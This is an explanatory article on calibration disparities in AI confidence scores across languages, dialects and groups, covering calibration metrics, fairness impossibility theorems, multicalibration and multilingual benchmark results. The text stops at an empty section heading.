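# Calibration disparities across languages, dialects and user groups

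## What calibration means and how it can differ between groups

Calibration is the match between how confident an AI system is in its answers and how often those answers are right. Confidence here means the probability the system gives, in numbers or in words, that its own answer is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a standard source for the definitions, illustrate the idea with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8. If the system is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. With $\hat{Y}$ for the system's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

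$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups of users, such as people who write in Swahili or a regional dialect, or patients from a minority. These differences between groups are called calibration disparities.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which is different from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't help users identify the wrong answers. If a model is right 95% of the time but reports 60% confidence, it is accurate but badly calibrated. A model can therefore be much less accurate in one language than in another without any calibration disparity, provided its confidence drops along with its accuracy.

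A system is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its average confidence is below its accuracy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measure overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value means the system is overconfident. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead subtract confidence from the outcome, so overconfidence is negative.

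### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The most direct measure of confidence uses these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the option the model picks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, prefer multiple-choice questions partly because both the confidence and the right answer are unambiguous. Decision models are language models that developers have trained further to return a probability for each option of a fixed question, so their output includes this measure of confidence.

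Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$. Another method, used in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence.

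A user can get a model's stated confidence by asking for it, without access to the token probabilities. For example, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompt a model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A person reading a chatbot's reply can see this kind of confidence, along with looser signals such as hedging. But the stated number is generated text and need not match the token probabilities.

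The remaining method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 samples give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 75%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reasons that a confident model should produce stable answers, but notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. The method also requires deciding which differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses another language model for this. In a multilingual test, that second model would presumably need to be good at every language too.

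A model may be well calibrated on one of these measurements and poorly on another. Even a single method can give different results depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so the same answer gets a different score after a bare question than after a long instruction. A claim that a model is overconfident in some language is therefore incomplete without the confidence signal and the prompt used.

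### Measuring the mismatch

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common summary. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin $B_m$ the evaluator compares average confidence with the share of right answers, then averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|.$$

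A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, which removes this direction, so two languages with an ECE of 10% may need opposite corrections. ECE also changes with the number of bins and tends to be too high when the bins hold few answers.

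The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer has a Brier score of 0.04 and a wrong one has a score of 0.64. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, whereas the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

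The price is that the Brier score mixes calibration with other things. Take a batch of answers that all carry confidence $p$, of which a share $a$ is right. The score works out as

$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2 = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The first term on the right is miscalibration. The second depends only on accuracy and is largest when the model is right half the time. So a model that is less accurate in another language than in English can have a worse Brier score there, even if its confidence matches its accuracy in both languages. A gap in Brier scores between two groups is therefore not by itself evidence of a gap in calibration.

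AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

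A model can be well calibrated but poor at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, or the reverse. The model that always reports 70%, and is right 70% of the time, has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, and is right half the time, has an AUROC of 100% but is overconfident by nearly 50 points.

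Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two measures for deployment because it doesn't show whether the scores themselves are meaningful. But an operator with enough labelled answers can relabel well-ranked scores without changing their order (99% becomes "right", 98% becomes "wrong"), while no relabelling that keeps the order can fix a bad ranking. An operator with no labelled answers in a language can't relabel the scores and has to use them as reported.

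### A worked example: 80% in English and in Swahili

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and reports 80% confidence on every one. Of these questions, 900 are in English and 100 in Swahili.

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 747 | 83% | 80% | −3 points | 0.142 |
| Swahili | 100 | 53 | 53% | 80% | +27 points | 0.322 |
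| Pooled | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.160 |

All the answers fall into one confidence bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the pooled ECE is exactly zero. Yet the model is underconfident by 3 points in English and overconfident by 27 points in Swahili. At 80% confidence, we would expect 720 correct answers in English and 80 in Swahili, but the model gets 747 and 53. The surplus of 27 in English cancels the shortfall of 27 in Swahili, even though the English error is only 3 points, because English has nine times as many questions.

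The cancellation depends on the mix of questions. If the model moves to a service where half the questions are in Swahili, its overall accuracy drops to 68% and it becomes overconfident by 12 points, though the model hasn't changed. Matta and colleagues make the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence measure together with a set of questions, never of the measure alone. Their most extreme example is the subset of questions the model gets wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. That example is of limited use because nobody can pick out those questions in advance, but the language of a question is visible before the model answers, so a system could take it into account.

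Suppose the developer does this, and the model now reports 83% confidence in English and 53% in Swahili. Both groups are calibrated, and the pooled Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.152. Pooled AUROC rises from 50% to about 58%, because English answers, which are more often right, now get higher confidence. Within each language, every answer still has the same confidence, so AUROC stays at 50% and the confidence scores still can't separate right Swahili answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy in Swahili hasn't improved either.

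Checking each language separately reveals the problem only if someone thinks to split the data by language. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the regions where a model is overconfident may not match any label in the data. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a collection at once, even if the groups overlap, but someone still has to choose which groups to include.

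### Languages, dialects and whose group it is

Swahili represents low-resource languages here, meaning those with little text or labelled data available for training. Researchers use the term loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers that use it and found that the most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, though others included a shortage of software tools, native speakers or researchers. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Quechua, which the literature treats as low-resource, has millions. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) adds that a language can stop being low-resourced over time, so a measurement of calibration in such a language may go out of date.

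Dialects divide a language further. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) uses the word broadly, for regional, national and social varieties. For example, "I might could help you with that" is ordinary English in parts of the southern United States. Some dialects differ much more. Speakers of the Aomori and Okinawan dialects of Japanese may not understand each other, and the line between a dialect and a language is blurred. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) defines a dialect by its speakers' social background and a register, such as legal prose or text messages, by the situation. The distinction matters for testing because comparing chat messages in one dialect with textbook sentences in another varies both dialect and register.

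Calibration is hard to measure by dialect because test questions usually aren't labeled by dialect. A developer can fairly easily sort questions into English and Swahili, but the "English" row in the results still pools every variety of English. By the same arithmetic as before, a 3-point calibration error for that row could hide a larger error for a single dialect.

The members of a group can be a system's users or the people it is asked about. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) separates fairness towards the user, which it calls first-person fairness, from third-person fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. In one of its examples, a user named Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter about Emily.

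Researchers who test calibration by group have to specify whether they mean the group of the person asking or of the person the question is about. The asker's group shows in the question's language or dialect, or perhaps in a stored name. The other person's group shows, if at all, in what the question describes. If a doctor writes in standard English about a patient who doesn't speak it, a test that sorts questions by language will count the patient under English. Miscalibration also affects the two people differently, because the doctor sees the confidence figure and can discount it, while the patient probably never sees it.

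In medicine, the probability is often that of an event, such as a heart attack within ten years, rather than of an answer being correct. Calibration is defined in much the same way. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) counts a risk model as calibrated for a subgroup if the average predicted probability matches the event rate in that subgroup. This is weaker than the definition of Guo and colleagues, which requires a match at every level of confidence, because a model could overstate high risks and understate low ones but still get the average right.

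### From a calibration gap to unequal error

Much software acts on confidence without a person reading it. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence gate" for an arrangement in which a program handles a request itself when the top option's probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise defers it to a person. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity now offer interfaces that return such probabilities. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) gives classifying an input, routing a request and choosing an application's next action as typical uses.

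An operator might accept the example model's answers only when its confidence is above 75%, expecting at most a quarter of them to be wrong. All 1,000 answers pass this threshold and 200 are wrong, so the overall error rate is within the operator's limit. But 17% of the English answers are wrong, compared with 47% of the Swahili ones. Swahili speakers, who asked a tenth of the questions, received almost a quarter of the errors.

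Underconfidence causes unnecessary delays. If a model reports 70% confidence on answers in some dialect that are right 85% of the time, the same gate sends all of them to a person, and speakers of that dialect wait for answers that were mostly right. A guard model estimates the probability that a message is harmful so that software can block harmful messages. The software will block harmless messages from speakers of a dialect if the scores for that dialect are too high, and will let harmful messages through in a language where the scores are too low.

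Calibrating each group separately makes its error rate predictable from the model's confidence, but it does not equalise the service. As Yao and colleagues note, good calibration in two languages doesn't guarantee equal confidence in both. With the corrected confidence of 83% for English and 53% for Swahili, the 75% threshold accepts every English answer and no Swahili ones. All 100 Swahili answers, which previously went out unchecked, now wait for a person to review them, including the 53 that are right.

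## What the mathematics of group calibration allows and forbids

Service in the worked example was still unequal after calibration, and this is hard to avoid. In 2016 and 2017 several researchers proved that a system calibrated in two groups will usually treat them differently in some other respect, unless the outcome it predicts is equally common in both. They were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

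### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-scoring tool, was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's reporters compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk, and among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk.

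Critics replied that COMPAS was calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Northpointe added that the high-risk label was correct equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalyzed the data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were roughly correct. The groups also differed in their base rate, the share of people for whom the event happens. Among black defendants, 51% reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

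### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. Call a case positive if the event happens and negative if it doesn't. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.
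- Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. They also proved, in a second theorem, that a score can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

The reason is fairly simple, and Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a geometric version of it. Take all the cases with a calibrated score $s$. A share $s$ of them is positive, and each of these scores $1-s$ too low. The remaining share $1-s$ is negative, and each of these scores $s$ too high. Both products are $s(1-s)$, so the total shortfall among positives equals the total excess among negatives. With $p$ for the base rate and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ for the average scores of positive and negative cases,

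$$p\,(1-\bar{s}_+) = (1-p)\,\bar{s}_-.$$

If two groups have the same $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$, then by this equation they must also have the same $p$, unless both sides are zero. Both sides are zero only when every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0.

For a language model's confidence, a positive case is a right answer and the base rate is the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 83% of English questions and 53% of Swahili ones, is calibrated in both languages, and has an average confidence of 40% in its wrong answers in each. Its right answers must then average 92% confidence in English but only 65% in Swahili, so Swahili speakers get less confident answers even when those answers are right. Equal accuracy would remove the conflict, and a developer may be able to raise the model's accuracy in Swahili, whereas a court can't change how often people reoffend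 by adjusting a score.

Two groups can have different average predictions among cases with the same outcome even if nobody did anything wrong. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated. But the forecast on dry days was 80% in A and 20% in B. The mayor of A may complain that the forecasts lost the city tourists on its dry days, though nobody could have identified those days in advance.

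### Yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova's own result is about a decision, such as labelling everyone above a threshold high-risk. It links four quantities:

- the base rate $p$, the share of all cases that are positive
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of negative cases that the system flags
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of positive cases that it misses
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are positive

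Out of $N$ cases, $pN$ are positive, and the system flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ negative cases gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

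Suppose a filter blocks harmful messages in two languages. Half of the messages in language A are harmful, and a fifth of those in language B are.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful | 500 | 200 |
| Harmful and blocked | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless and blocked | 100 | 40 |
| PPV (blocked messages that are harmful) | 80% | 80% |
| FNR (harmful messages that get through) | 20% | 20% |
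| FPR (harmless messages that the filter blocks) | 20% | 5% |

The filter catches the same share of harmful messages in both languages, and its blocks are correct equally often in both. But a harmless message in A is four times as likely to be blocked as one in the other language, because a larger share of what other people write in A is harmful.

The operator can equalise the false positive rates, but has to give something up. Lowering the rate in A to 5% while keeping the PPV at 80% means catching only 100 of the 500 harmful messages. Raising the rate in B to 20% while still catching 160 harmful messages means half of all blocks there are wrong. The remaining option is to use a filter that separates harmful from harmless messages better in A.

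Harmful messages are probably much rarer than this in most real traffic. If they make up 2% of messages in one language and 0.5% in the other, the same PPV and FNR give false positive rates of about 0.4% and 0.1%. The ratio is still four to one, but few people are affected in either language. With harmful shares of 21% and 20%, the rates would be 5.3% and 5.0%, a difference that hardly matters. The formula can't show which of these cases is realistic; that requires counting harmful messages in each language.

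If a test set has the same share of harmful messages in every language, a gap in false positive rates between languages must come from the filter's performance. In live traffic, where that share can vary by language, the variation alone could produce the same gap.

### What remains possible

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers average scores, while Chouldechova's formula covers decisions at a threshold, where a calibrated score can have equal error rates in both groups. Chouldechova points out that calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPVs once a threshold is applied, and the formula allows equal error rates when the PPVs differ.

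Suppose the filter gives only two scores in each language. In language A, 450 messages score 89% (400 of them are harmful) and 550 score 18% (100 are harmful). In language B, 240 messages score 67% (160 are harmful) and 760 score 5% (40 are harmful). All four scores are calibrated. If the filter blocks everything above 50%, it blocks 10% of harmless messages and misses 20% of harmful ones in both languages. This is consistent with the theorem, because harmless messages average a score of 25% in A and 11% in B, and with the formula, because 89% of blocked messages are harmful in A and 67% in B.

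*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when calibrated scores can give equal error rates across groups, and provides an algorithm to find the most accurate scores that do. Applied to COMPAS, the algorithm could remove the disparity in error rates and keep the scores calibrated.

Pleiss and colleagues found that calibration is compatible with only one constraint on the balance between groups' average scores, for example that negative cases have the same average score in both groups. The best way to meet that constraint is to replace individual scores with the group's base rate for a randomly chosen part of the better-served group. The scores stay calibrated, but the method is unattractive because it makes them less informative until that group is served as badly as the other.

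In the two-language example, harmless messages receive an average score of 11% in B and 25% in A. Replacing every score in B with B's base rate would raise that average to only 20%, so no calibrated score for B can match A. Even to reach 16%, the operator would have to replace the scores of just over half the messages in B with the base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same limit with COMPAS. To match the two groups' average scores for people who did not reoffend, the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving everyone the group average. On a dataset for predicting income, they could equalise the false negative measure between men and women, but this widened the gap in the false positive measure. The constraint did little harm only on a heart-disease dataset, where the groups were middle-aged and older adults, because the two groups nearly met it already. They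 suggest that it may be better to choose one goal than to pursue a relaxed version of both. For COMPAS, they recommend better data or features for the group with the larger errors. That seems right for languages too, since making confidence scores worse in English does not help Swahili speakers.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to equal error rates as a goal. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward County data and assumed courts should detain anyone above 25%. The least damaging way to equalise false positive rates was then to set a lower threshold for white defendants and a higher one for black defendants. Two people with the same risk would be treated differently, with a standard too strict for white defendants and too lenient for black ones. This could harm black communities if the people released mostly reoffend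 close to home. The higher false positive rate for black defendants also did not mean that the predictions were less informative for them, since AUROC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones.

### Calibrated scores that treat people unfairly

Calibration within groups doesn't ensure fair treatment either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants. The bank scores people only by postcode area, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white residents of each area default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both. But if black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including those who would repay. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in American lending.

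The general trick is to merge low-risk and high-risk people and give them all the group's average risk score. A court could use it the other way round, giving every white defendant the same low average score so that none reaches the threshold for detention. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) makes the same point but reports no evidence that organisations have deliberately ignored relevant information.

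It can easily happen by accident. Suppose that of the 100 Swahili questions in the earlier example, 50 are easy, with 45 right answers, and 50 are hard, with 8. A model that reports 53% confidence on every question is calibrated, and a 75% threshold sends all 100 to a person. A model that reported 90% on the easy questions and 16% on the hard ones would also be calibrated, but the same threshold would accept 50 answers, only 5 of them wrong. Both models would pass a check of calibration in Swahili.

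Such a check also depends on the labels. COMPAS data record arrests, not offences, so if the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest rates and still overstate their risk of offending. A filter could also be perfectly calibrated to the labels of annotators who misread a dialect as hostile.

### Multicalibration

One way to address coarse scores is to require calibration on smaller groups too, such as easy Swahili questions as well as all Swahili questions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration for this purpose. Let $S$ be a group and $S_v$ its members with prediction $v$. A predictor is calibrated on $S$ up to error $\alpha$ if, after setting aside at most a share $\alpha$ of the group, the average true probability in each $S_v$ is within $\alpha$ of $v$. It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups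 if this holds for every group in $\mathcal{C}$.

When groups overlap, recalibrating each one separately fails, because a correction for one group can upset another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps going back:

1. Start with a prediction for every case. The original version uses 50% throughout, and later ones start from an existing model's scores.
2. Sort the predictions into narrow bins.
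3. For each combination of a group and a bin that holds enough cases, compare the average prediction with the share of positive outcomes.
4. If they differ by too much, shift all the predictions in that combination by the difference.
5. Repeat until no combination needs a correction.

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 400 answers, 100 in each row of the table below, and the groups are English questions, Swahili questions and medical questions.

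| | Accuracy | Start | After correcting by language | After correcting medical questions | After correcting by language again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, medical | 40% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Swahili, other | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| English, medical | 80% | 70% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| English, other | 90% | 70% | 85% | 85% | 90% |

The first pass through the languages calibrates both, but medical answers are still overconfident. Correcting those leaves Swahili underconfident by 5 points on average, so a developer who recalibrated once by language and once by topic would stop too early. The second pass through the languages corrects the underconfidence in Swahili.

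The process has to end because each shift reduces the total squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least some minimum amount, and that distance can't fall below zero. For the same reason, the correction does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose mean squared error is at most $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in any comparison set.

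The data requirement grows slowly with the number of groups. The original algorithm needs a number of labelled cases on the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples the requirement, though the computing time rises in proportion to the number of groups. Small groups are more expensive: halving $\gamma$ multiplies the requirement by 2.8.

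*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) has since improved the bound. It reports that about $\varepsilon^{-3} + \varepsilon^{-2}\log|\mathcal{C}|$ cases are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$, and that every method needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. But this $\varepsilon$ measures error relative to the whole population. If Swahili makes up 1% of the traffic, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% guarantees nothing about Swahili, because scores could be wrong by 100 points on every Swahili case and still satisfy it. Keeping the error in Swahili to 5 points takes an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05%, which makes $\varepsilon^{-3}$ 8,000 times larger than it is at 1%. A developer can avoid much of this increase by collecting extra Swahili examples, which raises the language's share of the sample. The bounds also leave out constants and describe worst cases, so they don't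 directly give the number of test questions needed.

Okoroafor also proves that for some collections of groups, measuring the multicalibration error of an existing predictor is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one. An auditor with a list of twenty languages can easily check them one at a time. The difficulty arises with collections too large to list, such as every group that a small decision tree could pick out from patients' records.

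Multicalibration can only protect groups that are identifiable from the available data. If nothing in the input distinguishes easy Swahili questions from hard ones, no algorithm can score them differently. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also state that multicalibration doesn't address unfairness in the data itself, including labels such as arrest records.

### Trials on language models

Hospital or loan records list attributes such as age, whereas a prompt comes with no labels. In an early application to language models, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, had to construct the groups. They clustered prompts by similarity and also asked the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They reported better calibration and accuracy than existing methods on several question-answering datasets, with models that are now old. One difficulty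 was that some combinations of group and confidence level held very few answers, so the corrections fitted noise. Their remedy was to correct larger sets, such as all answers in a group with confidence up to 60%, instead of those at exactly 60%. (Conformal prediction, which offers a set of answers in place of a probability, has group-by-group versions built on similar ideas.)

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on four question-answering benchmarks in October 2026. They found that calibrating by topic can hide large errors. Computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated as a group, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when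 it did not, although confidence was about the same in both cases.

Adding groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, reduced the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% compared with topic groups alone. Calibration error by topic stayed about the same, so the gain came mostly from telling right answers from wrong ones within topics. Correcting by reasoning groups alone, without topic labels, also improved calibration across topics. This method might also narrow gaps between languages, but the experiment didn't test that, and a model may express uncertainty differently in Swahili.

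There is also evidence that the correction is often unnecessary. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran about 40,000 experiments on 8 datasets with 10 models. The correction needs labelled data that the developer could otherwise use for training, so they gave the uncorrected models that data as well. On some tasks, ordinary training and calibration gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction, according to the summary in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026). *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that the correction generally reduced the error, though on one dataset the uncorrected model left little room for improvement.

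These results may not carry over to a multilingual chatbot. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for each task, and the largest had 90 million parameters, roughly a ninetieth of the size of Qwen3-8B. They defined groups by attributes such as education combined with age, rather than by languages that barely appear in the training data. Whether a correction is worth making in Swahili depends on how miscalibrated the model already is in that language. Finding that out takes labelled answers in Swahili, because it cannot be derived mathematically.

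## Benchmark studies that ask the same questions in many languages

The most direct way to look for a calibration gap between languages is to ask a model the same questions in each language and compare its confidence with its accuracy. Researchers do this with parallel items, which are translations of a single set of questions. If the English questions were about geography and the Swahili ones about medicine, a difference in calibration could come from the topics.

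Most of the recent results come from two benchmarks, MMMLU and Belebele. MMMLU is a set of four-option exam questions on subjects such as history and physics, with professional translations into 14 languages made for OpenAI. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages in 122 language variants. The passages contain the information needed to answer, so Belebele depends less on what the model learned in training than MMMLU does.

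Parallel items have the same content in every language, but they may not be equally hard for the model. The same chemistry question will probably be harder in Yoruba for a model that learned chemistry mostly from English text. Bad translations can add to the difficulty. For *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) checked 144 MMMLU items in six languages and found major defects in 38, only 2 of which were in English.

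### First findings, on older models

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, tested two early multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, in many languages after training them for each task on English examples only. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. mBERT showed no such gap on a test of commonsense reasoning, where its ECE was about 23.5% both in English and in the other languages. XLM-R's ECE was generally higher in languages with less pretraining text and in languages whose grammar is less like that of English.

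*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2026) used 1,190 questions in 12 languages, with each answer a phrase in a given passage. Averaged over five models, the share of exactly right answers fell from 68% in English to 44% in the other languages, and ECE rose from 7.3% to 18.0%. ECE grew by about 145%, while the share of wrong answers grew by about 70%.

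Both studies tested models trained on the task only in English, so the results are a weak guide to current chatbots, which developers usually train on instructions in many languages.

### Eight model families in over 100 languages

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest comparison, first posted in October 2025. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 MMMLU questions and 400 Belebele questions per language. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the same language. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it picked.

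The table gives their MMMLU results. The fourth column leaves out languages in which the model scored below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | ECE, other languages above chance | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 22.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 19.3% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
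| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 25.8% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 23.8% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | – | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | – | 64.7% | 56.4% |

Seven of the eight models had a higher ECE outside English. The exception, Olmo3, had a slightly higher ECE in English. In five models (LLaMA3, DeepSeek, Mistral, Aya and Qwen2.5), the 95% confidence intervals for English and non-English did not overlap, so sampling error does not easily explain the difference.

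Languages in which a model barely worked inflate some of these averages. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right and Qwen2.5 got 2% of the Yoruba ones. Guessing would have done far better, so something probably went wrong with the format of the answers. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Without those languages, Mistral's gap shrinks from 10.3 points to 1.8 and DeepSeek's from 17.1 to 10.2. Recalibrating a model that gets 2% of questions right would not make it useful to Yoruba speakers.

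Some of the figures for these languages also contradict each other. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE if both come from the same confidence scores, because averaging squared errors never gives less than squaring the average error. For Mistral in Hindi, the reported ECE is 0.398, whose square is 0.158, but the reported Brier score is 0.062. All such contradictions are in languages where accuracy was below chance.

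The gap in AUROC is more consistent. All eight models were worse outside English at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In the six models with results for each language, the gap is still 4 to 16 points when the below-chance languages are left out. The AUROC gap is also harder to fix, because recalibrating the scores doesn't improve their ranking. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119. The ECE gap fell from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5 to 1.6 in Qwen3, but the AUROC gap was 8.1 points in Qwen2.5 and 8.9 in Qwen3.

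Zhou and colleagues also compared LLaMA3's Belebele results with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used Common Crawl because Meta has not released LLaMA3's training data. Languages with a larger share had lower Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59) and higher AUROC (0.66). These correlations show that LLaMA3 performs worse in languages with little web text, but not that its confidence is further from its accuracy there, because Brier scores depend partly on accuracy and the paper gives no correlation for ECE.

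### The direction of the error

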